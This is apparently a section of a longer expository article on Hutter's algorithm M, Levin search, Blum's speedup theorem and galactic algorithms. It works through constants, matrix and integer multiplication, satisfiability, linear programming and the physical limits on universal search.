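Hutter illustrates the theorem with matrix multiplication. The standard method for multiplying two n × n matrices calculates n² entries, each with n multiplications and n − 1 additions. This takes n²(2n − 1) operations, or about two billion for n = 1,000. In 1969, Volker Strassen found a method that takes c × n^2.81 operations for some constant c.

Suppose M is given only the standard method as p*. Strassen's method provably computes the same product, and a program can evaluate its time bound, c × n^2.81, in about log² n steps. By Theorem 1, M therefore multiplies matrices in at most 5c × n^2.81 steps plus the two smaller terms. The guarantee also covers methods that nobody has found yet. If a program exists that provably takes at most d × n² log n steps, for some constant d, then M takes at most five times that many steps, plus lower-order terms.

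This guarantee is meaningful only for very large matrices. With c = 1 and a proof of 1,000 bits, 5n^2.81 exceeds c_p only when the matrices have around 10^110 rows, which is far more than the number of atoms in the visible universe.

Hutter chose this example because Levin search cannot benefit from a method that is faster than its checker. In the course slides *Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Hutter goes further and states that no method can verify a product faster than calculating it. This is too strong if the checker may use random numbers. Rūsiņš Freivalds published a randomised check in 1979 that takes only about n² steps, as *Matrix Multiplication Verification Using Coding Theory* (2023) recounts.

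To check whether A × B = C for n × n matrices, Freivalds's method picks a random vector v of zeros and ones. It multiplies B by v, multiplies A by the result, and compares that with C times v. The method never multiplies two matrices, only a matrix by a vector, which takes about n² multiplications. If C is wrong, the comparison reveals the error with probability at least one half, so running the method 20 times cuts the chance of missing the error to less than one in a million.

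Levin search would need more repetitions because it checks so many wrong candidates, but even for 2^100 candidates, 120 repetitions per check keep the chance of accepting any wrong answer below one in a million. With this checker, Levin search could benefit from multiplication methods much faster than n^2.81, although it would still multiply their running time by 2^l(p).

Hutter's point still applies to checkers that must never be wrong. According to *On Nondeterministic Derandomization of Freivalds' Algorithm* (2018), a deterministic check in about n² steps "remains elusive". M needs neither a randomized nor a deterministic check, because the proof covers all inputs at once.

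### From 5 to 1 + ε

In the 2002 paper, Hutter reduces the factor of 5 to 4 + ε, for any ε > 0, by giving process C almost all of the time. The constants c_p and d_p then grow in proportion to 1/ε, because A and B have less time. Hutter says he could not reduce the factor further, but Schmidhuber reports a factor of 1 + ε, citing a 2002 personal communication from Hutter. Hutter's summary of his book *Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2005) also gives 1 + ε, plus lower-order additive terms, while the later course slides use the simpler version with a factor of 5.

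A small change to process C is enough to reach 1 + ε. The original version wastes time by restarting programs. The modified version runs one program continuously and tracks how many steps remain in that program's bound. It switches to a new program only if the new program's entire bound is smaller than this remainder.

Once B has evaluated t_p(x), the remainder is at most t_p(x), because otherwise C would switch to p. The remainder falls by one with every step C takes, and a switch can only reduce it. C therefore finishes within t_p(x) more steps. If C gets 98% of the time and A and B get 1% each, M takes at most T_B + t_p(x)/0.98, so the factor on t_p(x) is about 1.02. Finding the proof and evaluating the bound take ten times as long as with shares of 10%, but the factor of 4 in front of T_B disappears, so the 40 in both constants becomes 100.

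Reducing the factor from 5 to 1.02 cuts the first term by at most 80%. For a 1,000-bit proof, the same change raises c_p from about 9 × 10^308 to 2 × 10^309 steps, so M becomes slower on all but extremely large inputs.

### The fastest program is among the shortest

Hutter's Theorem 2 states that, apart from constants, there is no trade-off between length and speed among programs with proofs. This may be surprising, because faster programs are sometimes longer. Strassen's method for multiplying matrices takes more code than the standard method, and a still faster method might take even more.

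Let K''(p*) be the length of the shortest program that provably computes the same function as p*. By Theorem 2, there is a program whose length is at most K''(p*) plus a constant and whose running time satisfies the bound of Theorem 1. Hutter constructs it by giving M the shortest provably equivalent program as the specification. The result consists of that program plus the code of M, which has the same length for every problem.

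Suppose the shortest program for multiplying matrices has 500 bits and the code of M has 5,000, so that together they form a program of 5,500 bits. Even if the fastest provable method takes a million bits to write down, the 5,500-bit program matches its growth rate, because it searches for the longer program and finds it. The longer program's extra code saves only a fixed amount of search time, which is part of c_p.

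Hutter was interested in this question because of data compression. Someone who compresses a program usually still wants to run it, and might worry that making it shorter also makes it slower. Theorem 2 shows that compression need not affect the growth rate of the running time. The restriction to provable equivalence also has a practical reason, which is that a computer can approach K''(p*) from above by listing proofs and recording the shortest program found so far. No procedure can do the same for the shortest program that is equivalent but not necessarily provably so, because program equivalence is undecidable.

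The first version of the theorem, in Hutter's *An effective Procedure for Speeding up Algorithms* (2000), mistakenly described the short and fast program as "provably equivalent" to p*. By 2002 Hutter had changed this to "equivalent" and credited Peter van Emde Boas with pointing out the difficulty. If the proof system were inconsistent, it would prove every formula, including one stating that some wrong program is equivalent to p*. M could then run that program and print a wrong answer. A proof within the system that M is always correct would therefore also prove that the system is consistent, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out for any consistent system of this kind.

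People can still have good reasons to trust M, the same ones they have for trusting the axioms. But process A will never find a proof that M itself is correct, so M cannot appear in its own list of programs. M also never changes its own code, unlike the Gödel machine, Schmidhuber's later design for a program that rewrites itself after proving that the change is useful.

### Programs without proofs or quick bounds

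Many useful programs have no good time bound that a computer can calculate quickly. Hutter's example is the travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest round trip through a number of cities. A program may provably find the shortest trip even though the only way to know how long it will take on a given map is to run it. M can still use such a program, because the actual running time is a valid bound. Process B evaluates this bound by running the program and counting its steps. This takes about as long as the program's running time, so M's total time becomes (5 + d_p) times that running time, plus c_p. M then has a huge multiplicative constant, like Levin search, and also a huge additive one.

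The same argument helps with programs that are faster than anyone can prove. If a program always takes n² steps but the best provable bound is n³, Theorem 1 guarantees about 5n³ steps using the provable bound, and about (5 + d_p) × n² steps using the program's own step count as the bound. The second guarantee is better for large enough n.

A more serious objection is that M would ignore a good heuristic that has no proof of correctness. *Universal Search* (2003), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, points out that a good heuristic for factoring might have neither such a proof nor a provable running time. Levin search would still use the heuristic, because Levin search only has to check the factors. Hutter replies that people who design algorithms for well-specified problems usually prove that they work, and often prove good time bounds too. He includes among these algorithms numerical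 methods that guarantee a certain precision within a known time.

For factoring, a more direct answer is to run the heuristic in parallel with a slow but reliable method, such as trial division. The combined program checks that the heuristic's factors are prime and have the right product, then sorts and prints them. If the heuristic fails, trial division eventually supplies the answer. This program is provably correct even if nobody understands why the heuristic works, and M can use its step count as a time bound. M therefore benefits from the heuristic, but with the multiplicative constant 5 + d_p.

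This answer requires a quick way to check outputs, so it works only where Levin search works. It also requires a single correct output for each input. A number has only one sorted list of prime factors, but a logical formula can have many satisfying assignments. If p* returns the first satisfying assignment in alphabetical order, a fast program that finds a different one does not compute the same function, and M will not list it. The programmer would have to change the formula that process A looks for so that it accepts any program whose outputs are provably satisfying assignments.

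For problems without a quick check, the objection still holds. A program may multiply matrices correctly on every input and be faster than all others, but M will never run it if its correctness can't be proved from the axioms. In Theorem 1, "fastest" means fastest among the programs with proofs. This restriction also makes the theorem compatible with Manuel Blum's result that some functions have no fastest program.

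Hutter concedes that Theorem 1 "does not help at all" with poorly specified problems. M needs a formal statement of which output is correct for each input. Nobody has such a statement for translating a poem well or recognising a friend's face in a photograph, so process A cannot prove that any program solves these problems.

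## Blum's speedup theorem: when there is no fastest program

In 1967, Manuel Blum proved that some computable functions have no fastest program, nor even a nearly fastest one. Every program for such a function is vastly slower than some other program on all but finitely many inputs. This is consistent with Levin's and Hutter's theorems, which guarantee a running time within a constant factor of the best program's, because Levin's bound also includes the time for checking answers, and Hutter's bound for his algorithm M covers only programs that have correctness proofs.

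### What the theorem states

Levin states the theorem for a yes/no function P. For any program that computes P(x) in time t(x), another program computes it in time O(log t(x)). The theorem applies to the faster program too, so a third program takes O(log log t(x)), and so on without end. If the first program takes 2^65,536 steps on some input, the next three take 65,536, 16 and 4 steps, ignoring constants.

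The programs in the sequence can't keep getting faster on a single input. Each may be slower than its predecessor on finitely many inputs, and later programs may become faster only on much larger ones. Any single input has a fastest program, which prints the right answer without calculating anything.

The theorem also holds, with a different P, if we replace log with any other computable function that never decreases and grows without limit, however slowly. One example is the number of times one must take the logarithm of t to get down to 1, which is only 5 for t = 2^65,536.

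Other functions do have a best program, up to a constant factor. Michael Rabin's 1959 compression theorem covers a wide range of time limits, including 2^n. For each limit, there is a function that some program computes in about that time and no program computes substantially faster.

### Building the function

In *An Overview of the Theory of Computational Complexity*, Hartmanis and Hopcroft prove the theorem for memory instead of time, because a machine can reuse its memory. They number all machines 1, 2, 3, ... and set memory limits h(n) that grow extremely fast. For an exponential speedup, h(1) = 1 and each later limit is h(n) = 2^(h(n−1)) + 1. The first four limits are 1, 3, 9 and 513 memory cells, and the fifth is 2^513 + 1.

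On input n, machine i has the limit h(n − i), so machines early in the list have much higher limits than later ones.

| Input n | Machine 1 | Machine 2 | Machine 3 | Machine 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | – | – | – |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | – | – |
| 4 | 9 | 3 | 1 | – |
| 5 | 513 | 9 | 3 | 1 |
| 6 | 2^513 + 1 | 513 | 9 | 3 |

To define the function's value at n, we go through machines 1 to n − 1 in order and find the first that answers using less memory than its limit. The value is the opposite of that machine's answer, and we cross that machine off the list for good. If there is no such machine, the value is "no".

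On input 5, for example, machine 1 may need 600 cells, which is over its limit of 513, while machine 2 answers "yes" using 7 cells, which is under its limit of 9. The function's value at 5 is then "no", so machine 2 does not compute this function. The function is computable because each input involves finitely many machines with finite limits.

Any machine i that computes the function must use at least h(n − i) cells on all but finitely many inputs. If it used fewer infinitely often, it would eventually be crossed off, because only finitely many machines come before it in line. Its answer would then be wrong on the input where it was crossed off.

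A faster program skips the first k machines. At most k of them are ever crossed off, so there is some input v from which no more of them are. The program stores a table of the function's values below v and of the machines crossed off by then. From v onwards, it simulates only machines k + 1, k + 2 and so on, whose limits are at most h(n − k − 1). On large inputs, h(n − k) cells are enough, including the overhead of simulation.

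Suppose machine 3 computes the function. It needs at least h(n − 3) cells, while the program that skips the first four machines needs at most h(n − 4). If input 8 is large enough for both bounds to hold, machine 3 needs at least 2^513 + 1 cells on that input and the faster program needs at most 513. The faster program is also in the list. If it is machine 1,000, the program that skips the first 1,001 machines needs exponentially fewer cells than it does.

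The same argument gives a speedup in time if the limits grow even faster. A machine can't use more memory cells than it takes steps, and the number of steps it can take without repeating itself is at most exponential in the amount of memory it uses. A large enough saving in memory therefore guarantees a large saving in time.

Hartmanis and Hopcroft compare a computer that performs an astronomical number of operations per second with one that performs a single operation every hundred years. They conclude that if a function has a large enough speedup, then for any program that computes it on the fast computer, some other program on the slow computer finishes sooner on all sufficiently large inputs.

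### Why nobody can find the faster programs in general

The table in the faster program is finite, so a program containing it exists. A computer can calculate the function's values one by one, but even if machine 7 was not crossed off during the first million inputs, it may be crossed off later. No general procedure can determine whether this will happen, so there is no general way to know when the table is complete.

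Storing less information does not solve the problem. *Ten Years of Speedup* (van Emde Boas, 1975) describes a program that stores only how many of the first k machines will ever be crossed off. The program simulates all machines until that many of the first k have been crossed off, then drops the first k. For k = 10, the number is between 0 and 10, so one of eleven programs is the right one. If the stored number is too high, the program never drops the slow simulations, and if it is too low, the program drops them too early and may give wrong answers. Even with the right number, the program remains slow up to an unknown point.

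Blum first proved that no computer can list programs for such a function so that the list includes, for every program that computes it, an exponentially faster one. If a computer could produce such a list, it could run all the listed programs side by side, as in Levin search, and print the first answer. It would not need a checker, since every program on the list is correct. This combined program would be at most a constant factor slower than any program on the list. But it also computes the function, so the list would have to contain a program exponentially faster than it, which contradicts that bound.

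Blum concluded in 1967 that no procedure can turn each program for the function into a faster one, but this does not follow, because such a procedure might work on every program without producing a complete list. In 1971, he corrected the mistake and separately proved that no such procedure exists when the required speedup is large enough. Helm and Young showed in 1971 that for some functions there is not even a computable limit on how long the faster program must be, and Meyer and Fischer showed this more generally in 1972.

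The obstacle is that every answer must be correct. Blum also proved that, under suitable conditions, a procedure can find much faster programs if those programs are allowed to give finitely many wrong answers.

### Why Levin's theorem survives

A yes/no answer is a single bit, with no evidence that it is right, so a checker for Blum's function has to compute the function itself and compare the results. Levin search counts the checking time as part of each candidate's running time. If the checker takes 2^65,536 steps on some input, every candidate takes at least that long, even one that prints the right answer immediately.

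Levin search is optimal for that particular checker. Blum's theorem guarantees that a faster checker exists, and using it would make the search faster, but each checker sets its own minimum time.

Levin's theorem rules out Blum's kind of speedup for problems whose solutions can be checked quickly. Levin search factors numbers and finds satisfying assignments for satisfiable formulas nearly as fast as any other program, so no program can be exponentially faster on almost all of these inputs.

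### Why Hutter's theorem survives

If M receives a slow program for Blum's function as its specification, M also computes that function, so Blum's theorem applies to M. For some program q, M takes at least 2^t steps on every input where q takes t steps, with finitely many exceptions.

If q had a correctness proof and a proved time bound that was tight and quick to calculate, M would take at most 5t steps plus lower-order terms. For a 1,000-bit proof, the constant term is about 9 × 10^308. Ignoring the time to calculate the bound, 2^t exceeds 5t + 9 × 10^308 once t reaches 1,027. On large inputs, M would then take both fewer and more than 2^t steps, which is impossible, so q must lack either the proof or such a bound.

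In fact, q must lack the correctness proof, so Hutter's theorem does not cover it. If q had one, M could use q's step count as the bound and would take at most a constant times t, plus another constant, which is again less than 2^t for large t.

Proving that a program may skip the first k machines requires proving that none of them will be crossed off after the program's table ends. If this were provable from the axioms for arbitrarily large k, M could find programs faster than itself, so there must be a largest k for which it is provable. For larger k, faster programs still exist and give correct answers, but M never runs them because it can't find proofs that their tables are complete.

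Stronger axioms may prove more tables complete, but any fixed set of sound axioms that a computer can list has such a limit.

A missing correctness proof matters only if every fast program for the same function lacks one. Monroe (2026), in *Hardness Conjectures as Information Constraints*, gives the example of a program that checks whether its input is a proof of a contradiction from the axioms, and prints 1 if so and 0 otherwise. If the axioms are consistent, the program always prints 0, but the axioms can't prove this because they would then prove their own consistency. M loses nothing by ignoring this program, because another program that always prints 0 without checking anything is provably correct. For Blum's function, however, every program exponentially faster than M lacks a correctness proof.

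### Speedup on infinitely many inputs

Blum constructed his function only to prove the theorem. Van Emde Boas thought it highly unlikely that a function built this way would also describe an interesting mathematical theory. Natural problems can have a weaker kind of speedup, in which the new program is much faster on infinitely many inputs but not on almost all of them.

Chen and Flum present an example by Larry Stockmeyer in which a computer can find the faster program. The problem is to recognise the codes of programs that do not accept their own code within 2^n steps, where n is the length of the code. Suppose program B solves this problem and its code has 1,000 bits. If B never accepted its own code, that code would be one B should accept, so B would be wrong. B must therefore accept it, but only after more than 2^1,000 steps, because accepting it sooner would also be wrong.

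Adding useless instructions to B gives infinitely many longer versions, and B is just as slow to recognise their codes. A new program can recognise all these versions by their form, accept them immediately, and run B on all other inputs. The new program is slow on its own code, so a computer can repeat the procedure forever.

Chen and Flum apply this procedure to a program that, like M, matches every provably correct program up to a polynomial. The resulting program is also correct, and is faster than the original by more than any polynomial on infinitely many inputs. The axioms therefore can't prove that it is correct, because if they could, the original would match it up to a polynomial.

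The same kind of speedup exists for every problem at least as hard as all problems solvable in exponential time. According to the literature that Levin cites, chess on an n × n board is one such problem. For every program that recognises winning positions, there is another program that is faster by more than any polynomial on infinitely many of these positions and at most polynomially slower on the rest. The proof translates Stockmeyer's slow inputs into chess positions.

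*Conspiracies between Learning Algorithms, Circuit Lower Bounds and Pseudorandomness* (Oliveira and Santhanam, 2016) proves a one-time speedup for a natural problem. The task is to learn what an unknown circuit with n inputs computes, by choosing inputs and observing the outputs. Brute force takes about 2^n steps. For many types of circuit, any method slightly faster than that can be turned into one that takes about 2^√n steps, or even fewer, with a smaller root of n in the exponent. For n = 100, ignoring constants, that reduces 10^30 steps to about 1,000. Unlike Blum's theorem, this result does not guarantee an endless series of exponential improvements.

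### Matrix multiplication

Strassen's method multiplies two 2 × 2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. The same formula works for larger matrices if each is divided into four blocks. Doubling the matrix dimension n therefore multiplies the work by about seven, which gives the exponent 2.81. Other formulas of this type give smaller exponents.

Don Coppersmith and Shmuel Winograd proved in 1982 that for every such identity, another has a smaller exponent (Monroe, 2009, *Speedup for Natural Problems and Noncomputability*). The improvement may be tiny. For example, lowering an exponent from 2.81 to 2.80 saves only about 13% of the work when n is a million, if the constants are equal.

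This does not prove that matrix multiplication has no fastest program, since a program can switch to better identities as the matrices grow. M does this automatically, so it eventually beats any program that uses a single identity. According to Monroe, some researchers still suspect that matrix and integer multiplication have a slight speedup.

### Tautologies and the search for a best proof system

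A tautology is a formula, such as "A or not A", that is true under every assignment of values to its variables. A formula is a tautology exactly when its negation is unsatisfiable, and Levin search never halts on unsatisfiable formulas. Recognising tautologies is coNP-complete, so it is as hard as any problem whose "no" answers have quickly checkable certificates.

An optimal program for recognizing tautologies would be at most polynomially slower than any other program on every tautology. Monroe proved in 2009 that whether such a program exists depends on a problem about nondeterministic machines, which can make guesses. The problem is to confirm, given a machine, its input and a number t, that no series of guesses makes the machine accept within t steps.

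The difficulty is coping with every t. Monroe showed that tautologies have no optimal program if and only if every program for the machine problem is slow on some pair of a machine and an input that the machine never accepts. Slow here means that the program's checking time for the pair grows faster than any polynomial in t. A better program could store that pair and answer immediately whenever it appears, much like the stored table in Blum's proof. The same equivalence holds for all known coNP-complete problems.

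Jan Krajíček and Pavel Pudlák had already connected the question to proof systems in 1989. A proof system for tautologies is a polynomial-time method of checking proofs in which every tautology, and no other formula, has a proof. Truth tables are one example, but the table for a formula with 30 variables has about a billion rows. A proof system is p-optimal if a computer can translate proofs from any other system into it in polynomial time. Krajíček and Pudlák proved that tautologies have an optimal program if and only if they have a p-optimal proof system.

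Chen and Flum use Levin search to prove one direction. Given a p-optimal proof system, they search for a proof of the formula in that system. Any rival program can be used to produce such a proof, because a record of its run is a proof in some system, and another program can translate that proof into the p-optimal system. Levin search runs the rival followed by this translation, along with all other programs, so it is at most polynomially slower than the rival.

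If P = NP, a polynomial-time program recognises all tautologies, and no other program can be more than polynomially faster. Proving that no optimal program exists would therefore prove P ≠ NP. According to *The SPARSE-Relativization Framework and Applications to Optimal Proof Systems* (Egidy, 2026), researchers generally expect that no optimal program exists, but the question is open. Nobody has found a p-optimal proof system for any problem outside P.

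Two recent results limit the methods that could settle the question. Many standard proofs remain valid if computers are given an oracle, an imaginary subroutine that answers certain questions in one step, whatever the oracle is. In 2025, Egidy and Christian Glaßer constructed an oracle with which tautologies have no optimal proof system. In 2026, Egidy constructed another with which tautologies have a p-optimal one. A widely believed strengthening of P ≠ NP holds with both oracles, so such proofs could not settle the question even under that assumption.

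Monroe approached the question through the Busy Beaver numbers in October 2026. BB(k) is the largest number of steps that any halting k-state Turing machine takes when started on a blank tape. Anyone who knew BB(k) could run a k-state machine for that many steps to find out whether it ever halts. No general procedure can compute these numbers, for the same reason that none can complete Blum's tables.

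Monroe considers adding the true value of the busy beaver number BB(k) to basic arithmetic as an axiom, and asks how hard it is to prove that the resulting theory has no proof of a contradiction within n symbols. A proof system for tautologies is optimal if its shortest proofs are at most polynomially longer than those in any other system. No optimal system exists if and only if every sound theory with quickly recognisable axioms lacks polynomial-length proofs of Monroe's statements once k is large enough.

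## How large the constants are, and algorithms too slow to use

Richard Lipton and Kenneth Regan, who co-write a blog on complexity theory, call an algorithm galactic if it has a better growth rate than its rivals but outperforms them only on inputs too large to occur in practice. Levin search and Hutter's algorithm have this weakness. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, writes that most of the algorithms AI has discovered lately also appear to be galactic (*What AI math is like*, vitalik.eth, 2026).

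### Matrix multiplication

Strassen's method is not galactic. One step uses seven multiplications of half-size blocks instead of eight, but 18 block additions instead of four. For n × n matrices, the standard method takes 2n³ − n² operations, and a single Strassen step reduces this to 1.75n³ + 2.75n². The second count is smaller once n exceeds 15, and at n = 16 the counts are 7,936 and 7,872. On real computers, the extra additions move a lot of data through memory, so the method only becomes faster somewhere between several hundred and a few thousand rows, but matrices of that size are common.

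Coppersmith and Winograd reached an exponent of 2.376 for matrix multiplication in 1990, and the next 36 years lowered it by only about 0.005, as Bill Gasarch recounts in Computational Complexity's *When is it plausible that a result is optimal?* (2026). In October 2026, OpenAI published a method with an exponent of 2.25. Amir Shpilka's *Exposition of OpenAI's Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (2026) soon gave an explicit version. In November, OpenAI proved that 2.25 is the best possible exponent for methods that only add, subtract, multiply and divide. According to Computational Complexity's *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026), any such method needs at least n^2.25/2 multiplications or divisions. This rules out an arithmetic method that runs in n² log n time, Hutter's hypothetical example. Nobody has proved a similar bound for methods that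 work on the individual bits of the entries.

The new exponent, 2.25, would not change practical computing, as Maier (2026) points out in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*. For n = 1,000, n³ is only about 178 times n^2.25, so a method that takes C × n^2.25 steps is slower than one that takes n³ steps if C is more than 178. If C were a billion, the new method would be faster only for matrices with more than a trillion rows, and it would need around 10^16 rows to overtake a method that takes n^2.81 steps. By Coppersmith and Winograd's 1982 theorem, no single identity gives an exponent of exactly 2.25, but a series of identities gives exponents that come ever closer to it.

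### Integer multiplication

To multiply two n-digit numbers, the school method computes n² products of digits. Faster methods are based on the sums of these products in each column. For 1,234 × 5,678, the column sums are 5, 16, 34, 60, 61, 52 and 32, and carrying turns them into 7,006,652. A Fourier transform converts the digits of each number into a new list of values. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and then reversing the transform gives the column sums, with far fewer multiplications when the numbers are long.

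In 1971, Arnold Schönhage and Strassen used this idea to multiply n-bit numbers in about n log n log log n steps, and conjectured that n log n was possible. Software libraries use their method for numbers with tens of thousands of digits or more. David Harvey and Joris van der Hoeven proved the conjecture in 2019 with an algorithm that arranges the data in 1,729 dimensions. Their first analysis applies only to numbers with at least 2^(1729^12) bits. Since 1729^12 is about 7 × 10^38, the number of bits itself has about 2 × 10^38 digits. For shorter numbers, the algorithm calls another method.

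Even without that threshold, the gain would be small, because log log n is only about 5 for a trillion-bit number. Harvey and van der Hoeven hoped that refinements might make their algorithm practical for numbers with billions or trillions of digits.

Most experts thought n log n steps was optimal for integer multiplication until OpenAI published a method in autumn 2026 that takes about n(log n)^(1−ε). Harvey (2026) explains in *On the recently proposed o(n log n) integer multiplication algorithm* that the method builds directly on the 1,729-dimensional algorithm. It combines the simplest steps of many small transforms into larger transforms, called Walsh transforms, and saves a little work when it can process a huge batch of these together.

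In the first version, ε was 2^-182. Other contributors have since raised it to 2^-14.38, or about 1/21,000, and verified the algorithm in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. If the two methods had equal constants, the new one would take half as long as the old one once the number of bits, n, reached 2^(2^21,321). The exponent, 2^21,321, has about 6,400 digits.

### Graph minors

A graph is a set of nodes joined by edges. Its minors are the graphs that remain after deleting nodes or edges, or shrinking edges so that their two ends merge. Neil Robertson and Paul Seymour proved that for every fixed graph H, an algorithm exists that tests in O(n³) steps whether a graph with n nodes contains H as a minor. They also proved that any property that passes from a graph to all its minors has a finite list of forbidden minors. Together, these results give a cubic-time test for every such property.

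One of these properties is being drawable on a flat sheet without crossing edges, which has two forbidden minors. Researchers have found more than 17,000 forbidden minors for drawings on the surface of a doughnut, and they don't know whether the list is complete. The theorem guarantees that a complete list exists but gives no way to find it, much as Blum's theorem guarantees tables that nobody can complete.

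The constant hidden in O(n³) depends on H. In 1987, David Johnson estimated it using towers of powers of two. A tower of four twos, 2^(2^(2^2)), equals 65,536, and a tower of five has 19,729 digits. For a graph H with only four nodes, Johnson's estimate exceeds a tower of 65,536 twos. Johnson remarked that, for any graph that fits into the known universe, an algorithm taking n^70 steps would be preferable to one taking this constant number of steps.

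Practical algorithms exist for some of the same properties. In 1974, John Hopcroft and Robert Tarjan published a linear-time test for whether a graph can be drawn in the plane without edges crossing, and programmers routinely use such tests.

### Satisfiability and linear programming

The exponential-time hypothesis stated that deciding whether a formula with n variables is satisfiable takes at least 2^(cn) steps for some fixed c > 0, even if each clause contains only three variables or their negations. OpenAI refuted it in October 2026. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Fortnow, Computational Complexity, 2026) gives the new algorithm's running time as 2^O(n log log n/√log n), times a polynomial in the size of the formula.

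Suppose the constant in the exponent is 1, the logarithms are base 2 and the polynomial is ignored. For a thousand variables, the exponent is about 1,050, which is worse than the 1,000 for trying every assignment. The new bound beats exhaustive search only above 65,536 variables. For a million variables, the exponent is about 3% smaller than for exhaustive search, and halving it takes 2^256 variables, or about 10^77.

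The real constants are worse. Recht writes in *Galactus the Devourer* (2026) that the algorithm resorts to exhaustive search for formulas with fewer than 10^(10^25) variables, a figure Recht got from ChatGPT. Practical solvers set variables one at a time and, when they reach a contradiction, record a new clause that keeps them from repeating the mistake. Fortnow predicts in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that no version of the new algorithm will ever beat these solvers.

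Levin search runs every algorithm, including the new one, so its running time on satisfiable formulas of this kind was already subexponential in 1973, though nobody knew it then.

Linear programming looks for the best solution under linear constraints, such as the cheapest diet that supplies enough of each nutrient. In 1979, Leonid Khachiyan showed that the ellipsoid method solves such problems in polynomial time, but the number of arithmetic operations it needs grows with the number of digits in the data. An algorithm is strongly polynomial if its operation count depends only on the number of variables and constraints. OpenAI published the first such algorithm for linear programming on 24 November 2026, as Kalai (2026) reports in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News on Linear Programming*.

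A strongly polynomial algorithm can still be slow, since a running time of n^1,000 would qualify. Everyday solvers also gain little from a guarantee that covers numbers of any length, because they store numbers in 64 bits. The theorem describes how the work grows with problem size, and it does not by itself show that the algorithm can compete with existing software.

OpenAI's companion result shows that theory can also make a good method look slow. Theorists usually describe the simplex method as moving from corner to corner along the edges of a many-sided shape. OpenAI proved that in some shapes even the shortest route has more than polynomially many edges, so this version of the method can't always run in polynomial time. In *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, Huiberts considers the practical relevance limited. The smallest such shape in the proof has about 10^(10^19)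 dimensions, according to the AI model that Huiberts asked. Real simplex software also changes the constraints slightly, and Huiberts and colleagues had already proved that a version with such changes runs in polynomial time.

### What slow algorithms are good for

A slow algorithm can show that a supposed barrier does not exist. Since 1976, computer scientists have had a fast method for planning round trips that are at most 1.5 times as long as the shortest one, provided that a detour is never shorter than the direct route. Some suspected that no fast method could do better unless P = NP, and tried to prove this. In 2020, Anna Karlin, Nathan Klein and Shayan Oveis Gharan improved the factor to 1.5 − 10^-36. For a shortest trip as long as the equator, this lowers the guaranteed maximum by about 4 × 10^-29 metres, far less than the width of an atomic nucleus. But their result proved that 1.5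 was not the limit, and Klein now expects the limit to be 4/3.

Harvey defends the new multiplication algorithm in a similar way. For large enough n, the seemingly tiny factor (log n)^ε exceeds log log n, the entire factor by which researchers improved the running time between 1971 and 2019.

Some impractical algorithms also led to practical ones. Khachiyan's ellipsoid method was much slower than the simplex method on real problems, but it proved that linear programming could be solved in polynomial time. In 1984, Narendra Karmarkar published an interior-point method that was both polynomial and fast in practice. Commercial solvers now offer interior-point methods alongside simplex.

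In other cases, hardware later became fast enough to run the algorithm. Robert Gallager developed a family of error-correcting codes in his 1960 doctoral thesis, but decoding them took more computation than computers of the time could handle. Engineers largely ignored the codes until the 1990s. Wi-Fi and 5G networks now use them.

### Universal search on the same scale

Levin search is galactic even though, unlike Harvey and van der Hoeven's algorithm, it can overtake a rival method at an ordinary input size. Suppose a 100-bit program solves a problem in n² steps, and the only known method tries all 2^n candidates. Levin search takes about 2^100 times as long as the program it finds, so it overtakes the known method at n = 114, where both take more than 10^34 steps. Larger inputs don't help, because the factor of 2^100 stays the same while the program's own running time grows.

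The table below shows the search time for a program that needs 1,000 steps, including the check. Run alone, the program would finish in a millionth of a second at a billion steps per second. The last column assumes 10^18 steps per second, roughly the speed of the largest supercomputers, and perfect use of all their processors.

| Length of the solver | Factor 2^l(p) | At 10^9 steps per second | At 10^18 steps per second |
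|---|---|---|---|
| 20 bits | 1 million | 1 second | 1 nanosecond |
| 50 bits | 10^15 | 36 years | 1 second |
| 100 bits | 10^30 | 4 × 10^16 years | 40 million years |
| 500 bits | 3 × 10^150 | 10^137 years | 10^128 years |

Five hundred bits is about 62 typed characters, or one line of code. Trevisan (2010), in *The Program-Enumeration Bottleneck in Average-Case Complexity Theory*, warns that Levin's algorithm may already be extremely slow when the best solver is about ten bytes (80 bits) long. The supercomputer in the table would need 38 years to find an 80-bit solver. Hutter's algorithm avoids Levin's multiplicative factor but adds a constant that, for a 1,000-bit proof, is larger than any step count used for the table.

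Adding a built-in sorting instruction to a programming language makes sorting programs very short but lowers the probability of other programs, so the designer has to know which instructions will be useful.

### The limits of physics

Every additional bit doubles the search time, so a thousandfold increase in computing speed allows only ten more bits. Schmidhuber used estimates by the physicists Hans-Joachim Bremermann and Seth Lloyd to calculate how fast computers could become. A one-kilogram computer can perform at most about 10^51 operations per second, so one with the mass of the sun, about 2 × 10^30 kilograms, could perform at most about 2 × 10^81.

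Suppose such a computer has to find a 200-bit program that runs for 10^20 steps. The search takes 2^200 × 10^20 steps, or about 1.6 × 10^80, which the computer completes in less than a tenth of a second. Schmidhuber allows one minute, which is enough to find a program of up to 209 bits with the same running time. For a 300-bit program with that running time, the search takes 2 × 10^110 steps, or about 3 × 10^21 years.

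A computer that could finish the 300-bit search within a century would need the mass of about 3 × 10^19 suns, while the Milky Way has only a few hundred billion stars. Because nothing travels faster than light, no one could gather that much mass quickly, so Schmidhuber expects such problems to remain out of reach for centuries.

The sun-sized computer would be about 2 × 10^72 times as powerful as one present-day processor. That is enough to search strings that are 240 bits longer, or 30 typed characters.

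Schmidhuber also quotes Levin as saying that "only math nerds would consider 2^500 finite". If all the ordinary matter in the observable universe, about 10^53 kilograms, had been computing at the physical limit since the Big Bang, it would have performed about 10^121 operations, far fewer than 2^500, which is about 10^150.

The limit applies only to the part of the program the search has to find. Schmidhuber's 200 bits are added to code the computer already has from earlier problems, so the complete program can be much longer.

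### Can the constant be removed?

Luca Trevisan asked whether a universal search could have a slowdown that is polynomial in the program's length instead of exponential. If the slowdown were the cube of the length, it would be a factor of a million for a 100-bit program instead of about 10^30. Trevisan proved that such a search exists for satisfiability only if P = NP.

For any satisfiable formula F, there is a program that stores a satisfying assignment for F in its code. The program prints this assignment when its input is F, and tries all possible assignments for any other input. It is only slightly longer than F and solves F almost immediately.

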